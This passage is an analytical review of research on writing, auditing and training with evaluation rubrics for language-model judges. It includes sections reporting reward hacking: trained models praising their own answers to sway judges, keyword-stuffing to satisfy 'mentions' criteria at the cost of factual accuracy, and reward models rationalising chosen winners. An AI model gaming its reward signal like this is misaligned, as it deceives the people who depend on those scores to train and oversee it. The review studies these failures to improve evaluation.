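Each repair improved the property it targeted, but agreement among the judges fell every time. Selecting by human preferences increased the judges' agreement with people while reducing their agreement with each other. This is almost the reverse of Han and Kim's result on SummEval, where the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. The two experiments use different data and measures, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable, but together they show that the two kinds of agreement can change separately, even in opposite directions.

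Selecting criteria by preference replaces some criteria with others that better fit the choices of the people in the dataset, including whatever tastes or oversights influenced those choices. It doesn't try to clarify the old target. That is legitimate for a rubric meant to predict preferences, and Roy and colleagues exclude rules that should override preferences, such as safety requirements. The gain also depends on the judge. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge in the test, even the rubric selected by preferences did worse than no rubric.

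Edits that close exploits can come closer to pure clarification. In the example of the invented 60-day return window, an author could add "Give no credit for policy details that contradict the shop's policy", which someone who already wanted factual answers would accept as a correction. Other cases depend on what the criterion was meant to reward, and Roy and colleagues leave that decision to another language model. A majority of three human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the exploits it had identified, so some edits may have penalised responses that people would have considered acceptable.

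## Observation: how people write criteria, and what audits find in finished documents

The repair experiments start from a finished rubric, but an author may not know what they want until they have read some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people work out what they wanted. All nine had built products with language models, and they included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. The researchers recruited them through a Twitter post. Each participant spent up to 40 minutes thinking aloud while using EvalGen, a program that helps people write criteria and turn them into automatic checks.

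### How EvalGen works

The participants evaluated GPT-3.5 Turbo on a task with 100 tweets. The prompt told the model to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, such as people or companies, and to describe each in one sentence. It also told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. EvalGen then works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria. The user can edit them, delete them or add others. Users can also write their own criteria or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
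2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is either a piece of code or a prompt for an LLM judge.
3. While the checks run, the user marks outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check that best matches the user's marks and displays how well it does.

The match depends on two figures. Coverage (C) is the share of the user's bad outputs that the check fails, and the false failure rate (F) is the share of good outputs that it also fails. EvalGen combines them as

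alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

In a separate test on 100 product descriptions, the researchers chose four criteria themselves. The resulting checks had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39, which gives an alignment of 0.66. SPADE, a fully automatic system, used nine checks and had a coverage of only 0.49 at the same false failure rate. On summaries of medical calls, EvalGen needed fewer checks than SPADE but was no better at finding bad outputs. Members of the same team chose the criteria and graded the outputs, so the test shows little about how other people's criteria would perform.

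### Criteria drift

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them decide what their criteria are.

Two participants had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns.

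Another criterion was ambiguous. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the output, but one thought the model shouldn't extract anything from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched for the # character and so suited only the second participant. The first could have graded all 100 outputs without getting a better check, because every candidate check used the same reading. One participant said of such decisions, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

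This is a problem for anyone who fixes a rubric in advance. They must either keep a criterion that no longer reflects what they want or change it and regrade everything. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

Drift can also distort a comparison. Suppose a developer tests two prompts, and with each one, 60% of outputs contain only proper nouns and another 30% contain mostly proper nouns. If the developer grades the first prompt under the "all" rule and the second under the "most" rule, the pass rate rises from 60% to 90% without any improvement in the outputs.

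Some changes of mind are more worrying than others. An author who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of error may have included it from the start had they thought of it. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying because it can pass outputs that should fail by the original criterion. The participants may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered the standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage.

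EvalGen's design probably also made grading harder. Participants gave each output a single mark, and a good mark counted as meeting every criterion. Three participants struggled to keep all their criteria in mind. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants answered from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, since people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes. They may be right, but no participant graded for long enough to test this, and only three went back to revise their criteria in EvalGen. All nine participants were experienced developers working on much the same small task.

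### Learning from outputs or fitting them

An author who revises criteria after reading model outputs may fit the criteria too closely to those outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after reading outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant worked on three requests in one field, such as advice on breakfast cereals or feedback on a student's algebra. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about 15 minutes refining and adding criteria while reading three model responses. Five language models also wrote criteria in these two stages.

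Before reading any responses, the experts mostly drew on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Lay users cared more about layout and plain language, while the models tended to repeat the request's requirements. The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian on some subjects. The last column counts criteria that dietitians added or refined, so a low number doesn't mean they dropped earlier ones.

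| Subject | Before reading responses | While reading responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personal circumstances | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Safety of a diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Ease of understanding | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 |

The responses evidently reminded the dietitians of qualities they hadn't thought to mention, such as being easy to understand. But the criteria of experts, lay users and models also became more alike, because all three groups wrote about features that were visible in the responses. One response began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added a criterion requiring the verdict to come "right away".

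Another dietitian added "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling" after reading a response that recommended these two harmful diets. This criterion catches the errors in that response but would pass a response recommending some other harmful diet. A criterion that describes what makes a diet harmful, such as cutting out whole food groups without medical advice, would cover more cases.

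Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of the change is real drift and how much is overfitting, because their study can't separate the two. No group wrote criteria twice without seeing responses, so some of the additions could come from having more time to think. The researchers also didn't test whether the revised criteria produced better scores. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing responses and return later, if there is money for it, to look for errors and omissions.

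A developer could check for overfitting by having the author revise the rubric using half of the outputs, then grade the other half without using either version. If the revised rubric matches those grades better than the original does, the author has learned something that applies beyond the first half. If the match improves only on the first half, the author has probably fitted the rubric to those outputs.

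### Criteria written without seeing responses

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria from the user's instruction alone. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction. A senior reviewer merged the two lists, kept the items on which they agreed and removed subjective or ambiguous ones. As quality control, the team then checked some of the rubrics on separate model responses.

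The researchers tested the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric each judge had written itself, and with the human one. The table shows how often each judge chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
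| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |

A rubric can therefore predict preferences well without being fitted to the two responses, and the human rubrics did much better than the models' own. Writing more criteria didn't help the models. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two items drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubrics.

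One instruction in the benchmark, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires a response to notice this, avoid calculating from a guessed rate and ask the user for the actual one. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates the savings over a response that asks for the rate.

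The model-written rubric assumes that the user wants a number even if the response has to guess the rate, but the human rubric also decides something that the request leaves open. A response could state clearly that it assumes 3%, give the result and invite the user to supply the real rate. Many people would find this more helpful than a question alone, but it would fail the human rubric's item about guessed rates.

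The gap of 22 to 28 points is probably larger than it would be for ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. That partly explains why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. The human rubrics also went through two writers, a reviewer and several checks, while the models mostly wrote theirs without such help. The judges predate the current generation of models, which may write better criteria.

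Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. The best of five published methods for generating rubrics recovered 53.8% of the human items. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. The researchers call these "hallucinations", but some may be sensible criteria that the annotators left out. Three of the methods produce about 13 to 15 items, whereas most human rubrics have four to six. A method that produces 15 items could match all five in a human rubric and still have ten unmatched.

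Even with human rubrics, the most accurate judge was wrong in 14.7% of cases. Some of these errors came from a missing aggregation rule. For example, one rubric required the response to name a real NFL quarterback and to be formatted as a screenplay. The first response used the right format but invented the quarterback, while the second named a real player who wasn't in the NFL and ignored the format. The judge marked both as failing the quarterback requirement, then chose the response that met more items. The rubric had no other rule for choosing between two responses that each failed an essential requirement.

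RubricBench's results are compatible with the finding about criteria drift. Its annotators wrote a separate rubric for each instruction, so they could work out what that particular user needed. EvalGen's users wanted one set of checks for 100 different tweets, and problems are harder to foresee across so many inputs. Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask their annotators to revise the rubrics after reading the two responses. Their results show that criteria written in advance can work well, but reading the outputs might still have improved them.

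### Four common defects in finished rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) developed a list of defects by auditing 85 finished rubrics for tasks such as coding, creative writing and research. Experts wrote some of the rubrics, and automatic methods generated the others. In the first round, three experts criticised each rubric in their own words, and GPT-5.2 grouped their comments into a draft list. The experts then applied the list to more rubrics and revised it over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of defect.

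The first version of the list has eight defects, four of which directly concern vague, incomplete or combined instructions. The examples below come from its guidelines.

| Defect | Task | Faulty rubric | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Summarise a study | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" (10 points) | A description or example of "clear" and "sufficiently detailed" |
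| Ungrounded | Calculate the totals of 30 invoices | "Totals are correct" (10 points) | The correct totals |
| Non-atomic | Summarise an article | "Summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" (10 points) | A rule for a summary that has only some of these qualities |
| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | 10 points for a professional tone and 5 for grammar and spelling | Any criterion for length or the subject line |

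The subjective criterion leaves the judge to decide what its words mean and where their thresholds lie. The label "subjective" covers both ambiguity and vagueness, which need different repairs. The ungrounded criterion has a clear target, since everyone knows what a correct total is, but an incomplete procedure. The non-atomic criterion lacks an aggregation rule. In the email example, the problem is the target. Even if both criteria were clear, the rubric would still give full marks to a 400-word email without a subject line.

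Qi and colleagues report how often the experts found each defect in rubrics from the two kinds of source.

| Defect | Rubrics written by people | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Non-atomic | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Misaligned or too rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% |

People wrote fewer subjective and non-atomic criteria, but more often demanded something the task didn't require. The guidelines illustrate this defect with a rubric that requires five academic citations in a haiku about winter. Making a criterion more specific can therefore replace one defect with another.

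The percentages are less exact than they look. They could all come from as few as 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. At that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 52.6% would run from about 30% to 75%, and the difference in missing criteria could easily be due to chance. The experts also disagreed on some labels. In the final round, their average kappa was 0.59 for subjective criteria, 0.54 for non-atomic ones, 0.73 for ungrounded ones and 0.69 for missing ones.

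Finding a defect doesn't show that it affects verdicts. On two of the generated collections, judges contradicted human preferences slightly more often when a rubric had more defects. Rubrics averaged 3.66 defects where the judge and people disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation was only 0.162, so the number of defects explains less than 3% of the variation in agreement. A simple count gives a missing subject line the same weight as a missing safety requirement.

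A rubric can also pass the audit and still produce disagreement. The guidelines exempt a subjective term if the rubric gives a useful example or rule, even if the term remains somewhat subjective. A later version of the list adds a defect in the weights, which a reader could miss by checking each criterion separately. In its example, a memo has to say whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives five points each for the filename, one technical figure and clear headings, but only one for the recommendation. A memo without a recommendation could therefore score 15 out of 16.

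Automatic audits are weaker than they first appear. Qi and colleagues used F1 to measure how well GPT-5.2 could find the defects. F1 combines the share of the model's warnings that were correct with the share of defects it found. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 for subjective criteria, but a program that flags every rubric would score about 0.85 if about 73% of rubrics have this defect, as the smallest group sizes would imply. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 for missing criteria, 0.64 for non-atomic ones and 0.44 for ungrounded ones.

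### Three judges and one model specification

An auditor can also have several judges apply a document to the same responses and see where they disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) does this with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Three LLM judges assessed 5,000 responses against it. They flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of the responses as violations, and their agreement was 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa).

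These figures imply that the three judges split on about 42% of the responses, or some 2,100 of the 5,000. The judges flagged 40% of responses on average, so two of them would agree by chance in 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. With a kappa of 0.42, they agreed in 0.52 + 0.42 × 0.48 = 72% of cases and disagreed in 28%. When three judges split, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of split responses is 28% × 3/2 = 42%.

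Differences in strictness explain only part of this. A judge that flags 48.1% of responses and one that flags 35.5% must disagree on at least 12.6% of them. The minimums for the other two pairs are 11.6% and 1.0%, so the average minimum is 8.4%. The actual average is more than three times as high, so the judges must often have flagged different responses.

Suppose, for example, that a specification tells a model to assume that users mean well and also not to help them break the law. A user asks how shops catch shoplifters, and the model describes cameras and security tags in general terms.

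| Judge | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Complies | The information is public, and the user has shown no bad intent. |
| B | Violates | A thief could use the information. |
| C | Violates | The model should have asked why the user wanted to know. |

An author could settle the case by adding that general information about security is acceptable unless the user reveals an intention to steal. This addition chooses one principle over the other, so it is a policy decision as well as a clarification. Judges B and C count as agreeing when kappa is calculated, even though they would want different responses. B would still object if the user gave an innocent reason and then received the same description.

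The disagreement rate probably overstates how ambiguous the Model Spec is in ordinary use, because the study generated requests that force a model to choose between legitimate principles. Some disagreements may also come from a judge that misread the response or overlooked a relevant passage. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since the test, so the figures apply only to the earlier text.

### Counting disagreement over concrete cases

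An author can locate a gap more precisely by writing short cases that differ in one respect and measuring how much readers disagree when classifying them. He et al. used a similar measure on real conversations to decide which rules to rewrite. The advantage of constructed cases is that the author can design them to test a particular word.

This example uses the campus checklist question about whether a reply states the cost of at least one way to travel. The table gives invented verdicts for five readers, who form ten pairs.

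| Statement in the reply | Yes | No | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus costs $2." | 5 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| "Walking is free." | 4 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| "The bus is cheap." | 2 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| "The bus is quick." | 0 | 5 | 0 of 10 |

The readers agree about a price and about a statement unrelated to cost. They disagree about "free" and "cheap", so the author knows what to clarify. Requiring a reply to give an amount or say that the journey is free would settle all four cases.

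The average is less informative than the individual rows. Here 10 of 40 pairs disagree, or 25%. If the author added six more cases as obvious as the first and last, the figure would fall to 10%, but the question would be just as unclear. So two documents are comparable on this measure only if their cases are equally difficult.

Counting disagreements also can't reveal a misreading that all the readers share, or a criterion that is missing. Readers could classify every case the same way and never notice that the checklist has no question about where the bus stops. Someone is more likely to notice the omission by reading a reply and trying to use it to get to campus, much as EvalGen's users discovered new criteria by grading outputs.

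## Training experiments: rubrics and checklists as a reward

During training, nobody acts on a model's responses and discovers that something is wrong or missing. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on writing, instruction following and decision support in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Each model wrote about 410,000 responses, and a judge model and some checking programs supplied all the scores, so a gap in the rubric could keep affecting the model until training ended.

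### From verdicts to an update

To train with a rubric, the model writes several responses to each request, and a judge and an aggregation rule turn each response into a reward. Several of these experiments then use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others written for the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

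Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the rubric for the campus request requires only that a reply "is thorough". The table shows four invented replies, all accurate. The judge has no description of thoroughness and gives more credit to longer replies. The last two columns instead use a criterion that requires the bus stop, the next departure and the fare.

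| Reply | Score for "is thorough" | Difference from average | Facts stated | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 25 words | 0.25 | −0.375 | 3 of 3 | +0.17 |
| B, 80 words | 0.50 | −0.125 | 2 of 3 | −0.17 |
| C, 150 words | 0.75 | +0.125 | 2 of 3 | −0.17 |
| D, 300 words | 1.00 | +0.375 | 3 of 3 | +0.17 |

Training on the vague criterion moves the model away from A, although A contains everything a traveller needs. The specific criterion gives A and D the same reward, so it no longer rewards length directly, but it doesn't discourage length either. The model may still learn to write long replies if they include all three facts more often.

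Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Weng and colleagues leave out the division because, with it, rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 can produce much the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the gap of 0.05 comes from the judge's guess about a vague word, the division can make that guess affect training about as much as a gap of 0.5 would.

Judges do sometimes guess when they score a response. The researchers took 100 requests with explicit constraints and scored the same 16 responses to each request ten times. A response switched between an above-average and a below-average reward in 18.6% of cases. Using programs to check constraints such as word counts reduced this to 11.8%.

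### Who makes the trade-offs

As with checklists, a fixed weighted sum or the judge itself can combine the verdicts. In what Shan and Shao call implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and their weights and returns one overall score.

Suppose a rubric for a medical answer has weights of 3 for the right drug, 3 for the right dose, 1 for a warning and 1 for a polite tone. An answer that fails only on the dose gets a weighted score of 5/8, or 0.63. Under implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria itself. It could give the same answer 0.1, because naming the right drug makes a wrong dose more dangerous, or 0.9, because the answer reads well. The judge therefore decides how to trade the criteria off against each other, and may do so differently for the next response. As the TradeoffBench results showed, it may also leave its reason unstated.

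A fixed sum lets a reader see the trade-off and object to it. It doesn't guarantee that a person chose it. In Weng and colleagues' method, GPT-5 writes the criteria and their weights before training starts. The reward for a request with constraints that a program can check is

reward = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

where the judge gives the overall score without seeing the rubric. The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. At the start, the judge's overall impression supplies a third of the weight in the reward. At the end it supplies none, and GPT-5's weights settle every trade-off between criteria. The researchers chose this schedule because early responses differ widely in general quality and later ones mostly differ in detail, but they didn't test other schedules.

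The number of judge calls also affects the choice. Each step of their training produces 512 responses. If each request had ten criteria and the judge scored each criterion in a separate call, a step would require 5,120 calls, compared with 512 under implicit aggregation.

### Checklists and rubrics against other rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) breaks each instruction into checklist items. A judge scores the items, programs check some of them, and a weighted sum combines the results. The paper then trains a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no separate reinforcement-learning loop.

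The natural alternative to rubrics and checklists is a conventional reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each response a single score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that follows the checklist paper's set-up, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. The table gives win rates against a reference model on two chat benchmarks, and its last column corrects for the tendency of longer responses to win.

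| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| LLM judge | 51.0% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Checklists | 54.6% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% |

Checklists did better than the LLM judge on all three measures, but the Skywork reward model did better than the checklists, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. Response length explains part of the reward model's lead, which shrinks on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correcting for length. The same correction shrinks the checklists' gain over the base model from 2.7 points to 0.9. Both benchmarks measure general preference, so they may miss the main expected benefit of checklists, which is that the model follows more of the user's detailed instructions.

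In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a separate rubric for each request and tried both kinds of aggregation. Shan and Shao list relative gains of 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, for a model based on Qwen-2.5-7B. They don't name the baseline, and they warn against comparing these gains with other papers' results.

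HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, while GPQA-Diamond has correct answers, so the larger gain is on the test that more closely resembles the reward. The model may have become better at giving health advice, or it may have learned to include the kinds of statements that rubrics tend to reward. A preference test with physicians who hadn't seen the rubrics would help distinguish these explanations.

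### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the model will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that learned to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which some judges took as evidence of relevance.

Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention it, so both get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate.

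To find such differences, the researchers compare responses from the current model with responses from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons per request yield about eight new criteria once duplicates are removed, and these are added to the original rubric. The reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If o3-mini added a criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant chemistry, the reward for the response with the unnecessary remark would drop from 9/9 to 9/12, or 0.75, and the other response would keep a reward of 1.

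Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, some of which the rubric omits:

true reward − rubric reward = sum of (weight × verdict) over the omitted criteria

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights of the omitted criteria. The error in the direction of the model's update has an upper limit proportional to that sum. Adding an omitted criterion with the right weight lowers the limit.

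The argument holds only if the new criterion belongs to the true set. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues treat "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable addition, but the sentence is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion based on it would reward a false statement. Their prompt makes such mistakes easier because it instructs o3-mini to base criteria on the two responses and not on its own knowledge.

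The experiment trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests and on questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The original rubrics, written by people, averaged 10.4 criteria for the general requests and 18.0 for the scientific questions. Adding criteria during training improved results by up to 8% over the original rubrics alone, across held-out requests and public benchmarks that included AlpacaEval and GPQA. It also did better than rewarding the model with a judge's single rating.

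The held-out requests kept their original human rubrics, so the improvement there isn't just a higher score on criteria that o3-mini had added. But the comparison with fixed rubrics changes three things at once: the rubrics become longer, they include a second model's judgement, and the criteria depend on what the trained model currently writes. Comparing the new criteria with an equal number that o3-mini wrote from the request alone would show how much the last change matters.

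### One-word principles and labelled examples

The criteria in these methods describe what a good response to a particular request contains. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used much shorter criteria, called principles, and relied on examples to convey their meaning. In their data, 55.0% of the principles are a single word, such as "clarity", and 35.2% are three words, such as "clarity of guidance". Each training example consists of a request, a response, a principle and a "yes" or "no" for whether the response satisfies the principle.

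The answers come from people only indirectly. Annotators wrote paragraphs of feedback on pairs of responses. A language model, DeepSeek V3, then extracted the principles and decided whether the response fulfilled them according to the feedback, quoting a passage in support. Three volunteers checked 126 of these extractions, and their majority verdict agreed with 88.9% of them, although the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.447).

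After filtering, about 33,000 labelled principles remained, with 1,414 different wordings, or an average of 23 examples per wording. A reward model trained on these examples can learn what people tend to praise or criticise as "clarity" without a definition, which is useful for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe. However, if annotators used "clear" in different senses, the reward model may learn a mixture of them, and an author has no written definition to read or correct.

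The researchers removed many of the hardest cases. They dropped "helpfulness" as a principle because it refers to overall quality. They also dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly fulfilled, because annotators may mean different things by words like "slightly". Finally, they kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after counting similar ones once. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but they contain little information about where "clear" ends and "unclear" begins, and the reward model still has to score responses that fall between the two.

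Even so, reward models trained this way beat conventional ones trained on matched data and reached 86.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The researchers also used this approach to train Qwen3-32B to match or exceed o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three chat benchmarks. A short criterion can therefore be a good reward if enough labelled examples accompany it. Someone who only writes "clarity" in a judge's prompt supplies no examples, so the result depends on how the judge already interprets the word.

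### Criteria that only test for a mention

A criterion can be specific and still reward the wrong thing. "Mentions the fare" is easy to judge, but a reply can meet it by including the fare anywhere, even if that doesn't help the user choose a route. Weng and colleagues, who use GPT-5 to write rubrics, warn it against criteria that a response can meet just by mentioning something.

One reason is that such criteria stop distinguishing between responses. Once every reply mentions the fare, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward. Subtracting the group's average cancels that amount, so the criterion no longer affects training. Another reason is that a model can meet these criteria by stuffing a response with keywords. The instructions recommend writing criteria about how a response uses its content, for example whether one part supports the next or moves the task forward. For the campus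 request, that might be "Uses the fare to help the user choose between walking and the bus".

Shan and Shao describe an experiment from Mahmoud and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based RL* (2026) in which criteria that reward the presence of a statement carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%. Its responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. The judge that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

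Judges without a rubric apply their own idea of quality, so their preference alone wouldn't prove that the model got worse. The lower score for factual correctness is stronger evidence. The model had learned to make more claims, and the rubrics put most of their weight on whether claims were present and little on penalising false or superfluous ones.

The recommended alternative might not have worked better. Deciding whether a passage "moves the task forward" takes more interpretation than checking whether it mentions the fare, and judges tend to agree less on interpretive criteria. The change may therefore replace a reward that is easy to exploit with a noisier one. Weng and colleagues' warning is a plausible design rule, but they never compared rubrics written with and without it, and they list the granularity of criteria among the things they didn't study systematically.

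### When the judge doesn't apply the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined cases in which the judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36.0% of them, the response met only one half of a two-part requirement. In 34.6%, the judge credited a statement that the response only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted something related to the requirement rather than the requirement itself. These proportions stayed the same throughout training and with stronger judges. Such errors can occur even when a criterion is clearly worded, but a rubric writer can avoid at least the first kind by splitting the requirement in two.

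Chen and colleagues studied a related failure in generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before choosing between two responses. Their model writes its own criteria, marks a winner or a tie on each, and then picks an overall winner. Training usually rewards such a model only for picking the response people preferred.

Suppose people prefer reply A overall, although reply B is better on cost. A model that marks A as better on every criterion still earns the full reward. The model could choose A for its length and then fill in the verdicts to match. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human feedback. "Verdicts" is the accuracy of the model's judgements on individual criteria, and "Criteria" is how well its criteria match those in the feedback.

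| Training | Winners | Verdicts | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example evaluations | 72.75% | 58.62% | 30.18% |
| Plus reward for the right winner only | 74.93% | 54.28% | 27.43% |
| Full method | 76.68% | 65.75% | 35.25% |
| Full method without the check on verdicts | 75.56% | 56.45% | 32.47% |

Rewarding only the final choice made the model better at picking winners but worse at justifying its choices. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that the model's evaluations had improved.

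The full method adds two kinds of supervision. Reference rubrics guide the model towards relevant criteria during training. A smaller model judges the two responses on one criterion at a time and is not shown the other criteria or the final choice. The reward includes the share of these verdicts on which the two models agree. Without this check, accuracy on individual criteria falls by more than nine points, but accuracy on the final choice falls by only about one.

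These percentages depend on another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which turned the written feedback into reference verdicts and did the scoring. Even the full method gets about a third of the individual verdicts wrong. The finding also concerns a model that writes its own rubric, so it can choose criteria that favor its preferred response. A judge given a fixed rubric can't choose the criteria, but it can still skew its verdicts toward the response it prefers.

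Better evaluations might also help train better chatbots, but the evidence is weaker. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from the full method raised its average on the three chat measures in the earlier table to 48.8%, compared with 47.1% when the Skywork reward model was used. The comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained with the version rewarded only for picking winners, so it can't show that supervising the verdicts caused the gain.

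### Separating specificity from other changes

None of these experiments isolates the effect of making a criterion more specific. In the closest test, Weng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B several times with the same requests, settings and budget, changing only the reward. IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, and WritingBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge writing.

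| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Judge's overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and checking programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The rubric did no better than the judge's overall score on explicit instructions, but did 4.7 points better on writing. The same judge scored the responses in both cases, so a stronger judge can't explain the difference. The rubric also added GPT-5's knowledge of what each request needed, split the assessment into separate calls and combined the results with weights. Any of these could have helped, even if the individual criteria had been vague.

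Training with the full reward also improved three other base models. Because GPT-4.1 judges three of the five benchmarks in that comparison, the researchers asked three people to compare responses from the DeepSeek model before and after training. On 150 requests, the majority preferred the trained model's response in 50.7% of cases and the original's in 8.7%, with no clear preference in the rest. This makes it less likely that the model only learned to write responses that other models rate highly, but it doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible for the improvement.

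EvoLM (Li et al., 2026), which Shan and Shao discuss, gives a more direct hint that precise criteria help. The method revises its rubrics during training, and it changed one criterion from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to a statement of the correct answer, 144. Rubrics developed with a small judge became more precise and produced better models than rubrics developed with larger judges, which could cope with vaguer wording. The added precision may have caused the improvement, but the size of the judge also differed. Stating the answer also gives the judge a fact it might not have worked out, so the revision does more than clarify "accuracy".

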